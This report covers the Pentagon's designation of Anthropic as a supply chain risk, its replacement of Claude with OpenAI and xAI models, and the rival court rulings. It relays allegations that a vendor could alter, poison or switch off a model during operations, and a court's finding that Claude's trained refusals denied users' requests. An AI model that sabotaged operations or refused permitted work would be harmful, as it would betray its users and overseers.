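If the deployment works as OpenAI described, OpenAI can in practice block requests, which Anthropic could not do once a model was deployed. The Pentagon had complained that a supplier might interfere with its software during an operation, yet it accepted OpenAI, which runs and updates the filters. But OpenAI conceded the principle that the law, not the vendor, sets the limits on use.

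OpenAI's protections, as written, were weaker than its red lines suggested. It said it was confident that the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, partly because existing laws "heavily restrict" domestic surveillance by the department, but those laws leave room for agencies to buy and analyse commercial data. Keeping a model in the cloud makes it harder to build into a drone that must work offline, but would not obviously prevent the model from choosing targets for a connected weapon.

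Critics quickly raised the surveillance problem. On 2 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was adding language to the agreement "to make our principles very clear", including wording that OpenAI said would prevent domestic spying. Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. The Intercept (2026) was unconvinced, writing that the company's muddled messaging that week raised further questions about how far it would go along with the government. Notebookcheck noted that the original published terms had combined the red lines with a reference to existing intelligence authorities, which critics considered open to interpretation.

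Amodei was harsher in private. In a memo to staff on 27 February, which the technology news site The Information published on 4 March, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". He also wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump and had backed AI regulation. Amodei was writing about his main competitor on the day he lost a large customer to it, before OpenAI revised the terms. The memo was published on the same day as Michael's "very close" email, and no deal followed.

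OpenAI said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated. It also said that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same agreement, and that it hoped other companies would consider it.

Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were also negotiating to enter classified systems. Axios reported in February that the Pentagon was insisting that each company allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". An official claimed that one of the three rivals had already agreed and that the others were more flexible than Anthropic. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the department was testing models from all three as replacements.

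### Removing Claude from military systems

In a memo, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. The district court dates the memo to 5 March, while CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it to 6 March. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare, and contractors also had to stop using the products on defence work.

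Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that Davies had kept the power to authorise continued use "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical national security work with no viable alternative. The Pentagon might therefore keep using Claude longest for work where a failure would do the most harm.

A person familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude's main task in the war with Iran at the time was to sift intelligence reports, find patterns in them and summarise the results. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was using AI to process about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving these operations to other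 models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, and Davies's first memo implied 2 September. On 2 April she issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the period and moved the deadline to 29 September. The one important change, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), was that Davies dropped the statement that Anthropic was "an unacceptable supply chain risk". She gave no reason, but a week earlier the California court had suspended the designation under section 3252 while leaving the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

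The order moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Even finding the products could be difficult, because software companies build on one another's products and a customer may not know that an application uses Claude.

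By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to Michael, who told reporters that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". Maven's users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both.

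Michael had a strong incentive to present the change as a success, and he offered no test results. Another US official told Vincent that he paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That is more evidence about those systems than about the replacement models, because he complained that GenAI.mil did not let him build agents or connect the model to his email.

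In early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude. The BBC cited sources who said the Maven Smart System was still using Claude only days earlier. If they were right, Michael's statement that Maven had moved off Claude months before was wrong or left out some remaining uses, though the Pentagon could still have stopped by October. Either way, the Pentagon kept using Claude for at least six months after calling the risk unacceptable.

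### Mythos and the rest of the government

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The company had briefed senior officials from several agencies before releasing the model externally, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive".

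Press reports at the time said the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it. The district court cited these reports without confirming them. If they are accurate, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was adopting a new Anthropic model while the department's designation under section 4713 was still in force. An agency might reasonably use Mythos to look for software flaws while keeping Claude out of weapons systems, but Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might hide vulnerabilities in its models, which would be a serious concern in a cybersecurity tool too.

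The disagreement within the administration became public in September. At a G20 innovation summit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." He told Axios that the company had done what the administration asked and was "back on the right side". Michael answered on X the next day that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, attributed part of the earlier hostility to personality differences under Amodei's leadership. Anthropic had since given Amodei's co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in its dealings with the White House.

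On 29 September, the Pentagon's deadline for removing the last of Anthropic's software, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with leading AI companies. Under it, Anthropic and five other companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

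## Was it lawful to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk?

By the time Trump signed that accord, both of Anthropic's lawsuits had produced rulings. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in August, and a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in September.

### Two statutes and two courts

In 2010 Congress passed what became section 3252, out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. A company can challenge the decision in an ordinary district court, so Anthropic sued in California, where it is based.

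Section 4713, enacted in 2018, gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power. An essay in Lawfare noted that it could apply to all federal contracts, while section 3252 covers only the Pentagon's. A company has 60 days to challenge a decision under section 4713, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear the challenge. Anthropic therefore needed two cases to challenge what was in substance one decision.

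The government had hardly used either power before. The Lawfare essay lists only one publicly reported case, from September 2025. Lin wrote in her March opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that the label had "never been applied to a domestic company".

Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the definitions of a supply chain risk differ, as the texts quoted by Lin and by the D.C. Circuit show:

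| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Target | A national security system, from design to maintenance | Covered information technology, from design to retirement |
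| Effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |

"Adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions on the law that became section 3252 described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". But "any person" can include a friendly supplier, and "manipulate" can mean either trickery or the ordinary handling of a tool. Much of the D.C. Circuit case depended on which sense Congress meant.

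### Michael's memorandum

Hegseth relied for both designations largely on Michael's four-page memorandum, which Michael wrote while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

In the part of the memorandum about technology, Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company could make changes the Pentagon would struggle to detect.

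The rest concerned Anthropic's conduct. Michael said the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. He said it rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it claimed a role in approving operations. He also accused the company of exploiting the talks for publicity and growing hostile in the press, and cited its question about the use of Claude in an operation. He argued that the restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met the definition in section 3252.

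In the California case, government lawyers later dropped the claim about deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. They argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version and that the Pentagon had lost trust in the company.

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic, and the section 3252 designation, but the Pentagon could still stop using Claude. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial because she found no dispute over the facts that mattered.

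**Retaliation for speech.** The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its opinions. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without them. Lin found direct evidence of motive in Hegseth's post, in which he accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and in Michael's complaints about the press.

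The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. Lin disagreed, partly because the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without recording a supply chain concern, and first raised one after the dispute had reached the newspapers. Courts allow the government more latitude to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this did not apply, because no ordinary customer could order private companies to boycott a supplier. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test.

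Lin's argument that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing is weaker than her others. She based it on government lawyers' statement that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed, but Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February had offered to spare the company if it signed. The timing also doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the clause or his criticism of it, because he did both in the same public statement. The language of the posts and the memorandum better supports her conclusion that the government was punishing Anthropic for the criticism.

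**Lack of prior notice.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair process before it takes away certain rights. Lin held that the government owed Anthropic a warning and a chance to answer before it damaged the company's reputation and removed its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. Lin thought a hearing would have mattered, since the company could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it had access to deployed models.

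The government could have skipped these steps in an emergency, but Lin found no evidence of one. She relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. It held that the government should have disclosed its unclassified evidence to the Chinese company Hesai and heard its reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

Lin read the definition in section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them for months. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". She also saw no reason to infer sabotage from one question about one operation, and noted that many technology suppliers could in theory slip something harmful into an update.

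The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent congressional committees six identical letters, none of which discussed any such measures. Pentagon regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, explaining that his office had taken over such assessments for AI. The government called these errors harmless. Lin replied that she could not presume a proper process would have led to the same result.

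Lin concluded that the Pentagon's reasons were probably a pretext, assembled to fit a decision already made. Michael produced his analysis one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates. Lin thought Michael's "very close" email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

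The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military suppliers cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin also found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully in dropping Anthropic on Trump's instructions. She ruled for five other agencies on that claim because they had taken only interim steps.

Anthropic lost entirely on one claim, that Trump had no authority under any statute or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had cited procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The loss made little practical difference, because she blocked the agencies, on other grounds, from carrying out the order.

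Thayer accepted her point that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review, but objected that she gave too little weight to the operational risk he saw in Anthropic's terms.

### Why the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion

On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April, during the war with Iran. In their order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they left for later whether the designation was lawful. They concluded that the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology in wartime outweighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

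As a result, contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judges acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" on which earlier decisions offered little guidance, and they expedited it. The judges asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. This was broader than asking whether it could interfere during an operation, because Anthropic shapes each new model before delivering it.

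Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the judges were divided at the hearing on 19 May. Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision. Unpredictability alone cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, because the Pentagon was replacing Claude with other large language models that are opaque in the same way.

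The Pentagon reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition to protect its right to challenge the outcome, Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. The court joined the two petitions.

### The ruling of 25 September

Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk under section 4713.

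Anthropic had argued that the statute targets hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority found no such limit in the text. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. They considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but its account quotes the opinion closely.

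The wording of the statute partly supports each side. Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the earlier items. Here "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that it also requires malice. Yet Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, and someone can "extract data" without malice. The majority's reading is possible, but its definition of "manipulate" covers what every software company does to its own product. Under that reading, the main restraint on the government would be having to show that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not be enough.

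This reading also explains why the fact that a deployed model is fixed did not help Anthropic. Section 4713 covers a product's design and production as well as its operation, and Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks before delivering it. The majority noted that the company builds such restrictions into the model and that they had stopped government users from getting what they asked for "on more than one occasion". It also described how Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a written set of principles and values. On this view, Anthropic manipulates a product to deny a use each time it trains a new version to refuse something.

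The majority also relied on the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation, which it said had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would "perform as needed and intended". A model trained to refuse some requests could fail a user at a bad moment. The two limits did not pose that risk, because they existed only in the contract.

The majority accepted that the Pentagon could act before giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Section 4713 allows an agency head to postpone notice when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The judges held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic received a notice on 4 March, but says in its brief that the formal determination arrived only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The urgency is also hard to reconcile with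 the plan to keep using Claude for up to six months, although the Pentagon might reasonably have wanted to stop new contracts at once.

The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, since he tied the threat to that term. But Lin had relied mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute, which could have embarrassed Hegseth in the middle of a negotiation in a way that support for regulation would not.

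### Henderson's dissent and the outside briefs

Henderson used the same methods of interpretation, along with the law's legislative history, to reach the opposite conclusion. In the passages CCIA quotes, she wrote that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means"; Anthropic had not deceived anyone about its terms.

Henderson also wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The more openly a supplier states its terms, the easier it would be to designate. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary says Henderson argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but her own words, as CCIA quotes them, show that she thought it did not.

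Fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs, in which outsiders offer a court their views, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Those filing them included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Thayer filed the only brief supporting the government. Several of Anthropic's supporters accepted that the Pentagon has powers over supply chain risks. In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Hwang and Roland (2026) acknowledged that Congress had given it substantial authority in this area, but argued that Anthropic was likely to win. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers in public.

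### Where the two rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about the definitions because the statutes differ. One covers adversaries who subvert systems, while the other covers any person who manipulates a product, so Anthropic might fall under only the second.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, which is the same in both courts. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had reacted to a refusal by the company. They differ partly because the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 exclusion, whereas Lin also reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott order, which went well beyond ending a contract and came with openly political insults. But Lin found the section 3252 designation retaliatory too, and Michael's memorandum was the main evidence for both that designation and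 the section 4713 exclusion.

The courts disagree just as directly about notice, and Lin has the stronger case. The Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic on the day it notified the company, and giving a few days' warning would have done the Pentagon little harm. Katsas treated the question about the overseas operation as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use, while Lin thought the record contained too little to show what the question was about.

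Lin's ruling removed the section 3252 designation and blocked the wider bans, but it left the section 4713 designation in place. Only the D.C. Circuit could set that one aside, and a district judge's reasoning does not bind that court. Civilian agencies could therefore work with Anthropic again, while the Pentagon continued to exclude it.

### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court ("en banc"). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. It also said Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier ones, including Lin's. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En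 Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split panel and the conflict with Lin's ruling make a rehearing more likely. The petition was still pending when he wrote. Granting it would not by itself lift the exclusion, which stands until the court sets it aside or the Pentagon withdraws it.

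On 2 April the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, so the government would have to appeal Lin's final judgment to overturn the permanent relief she granted in August.
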